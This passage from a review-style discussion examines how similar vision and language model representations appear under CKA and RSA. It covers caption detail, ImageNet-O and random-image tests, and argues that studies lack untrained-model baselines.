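More detailed captions can also raise similarity scores, as Huh and colleagues had already found. When Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write longer descriptions of the original 1,024 pictures, calibrated CKA between vision and language rose from 0.66 to 0.82 and calibrated RSA from 0.48 to 0.64. Both leveled off at about 250 words. So the overall geometry of vision and language models can still be quite similar, even though calibration removed most of CKA's trend with capability.

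How similar vision and language models appear depends on the measure. On ImageNet pictures with detailed captions, the scores between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of the scores between vision models with CKA, but only 51% to 58% with RSA. Koepke and colleagues traced this difference to a few large principal components. The RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.75 with only the top three components of each model to 0.55 with all components, while the CKA score fell by only 0.01. The top three components accounted for 80% of the CKA score's weight but less than a third of each model's variance.

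They conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organize the details within them differently. Their RSA results only partly fit this conclusion. For pictures within a single ImageNet category, vision-language scores reached 77% to 85% of the scores between vision models, a higher share than for all pictures together.

### Unfamiliar and random images

An informal replication posted online tested image classifiers on ImageNet-O, a collection designed to differ from the ImageNet pictures used in training. The correlations between the models' alignment scores remained strong, but were much lower for randomly generated images. The author took this as evidence that the models share a representation of natural structure, and that neither overlapping training data nor high model capacity explains the similarity. Readers have to consult the accompanying code to find out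 how the correlations were calculated and the random images generated, so the results are hard to assess.

The ImageNet-O result suggests that the similarity is not limited to familiar pictures. The random images are a weaker test, because untrained networks can also score as similar on photographs and dissimilar on random images. Testing untrained classifiers on both sets of images would show how much of the difference in similarity comes from training.

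### The missing untrained baseline

All four studies used only trained models in their main comparisons between vision and language. Huh and colleagues included one ResNet-50 with random weights in a separate comparison of 78 vision models, but a single untrained network cannot show how similar two untrained networks would be. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, as did You and colleagues. This tests whether two models' representations are related, but not whether training caused the relationship.

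An untrained vision model and an untrained language model would probably have a low similarity score, because one receives pixels and the other receives words, but the score might still be above chance. The most frequent captions Koepke and colleagues found in WIT were "coat of arms" (2,716 times) and "Town hall" (2,361 times). An untrained language model would place captions with the same words close together, and an untrained vision model might group coats of arms by their colors and outlines.

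Scores for untrained models might also rise with model size, because wider random layers reproduce the geometry of their inputs more accurately. Shuffling would not remove this effect. Running the same 204 pairs with random weights would show whether part of the trend with capability appears without training.

The lack of an untrained baseline also affects the comparison with models of the same kind. Two language models read identical captions, while a vision model and a language model receive different inputs. The high scores between two language models may therefore partly reflect their shared inputs, as they did for the untrained models in *Convergence Without Understanding*. The gap between those scores and the vision-language scores may then overstate the difference in what the models have learned.
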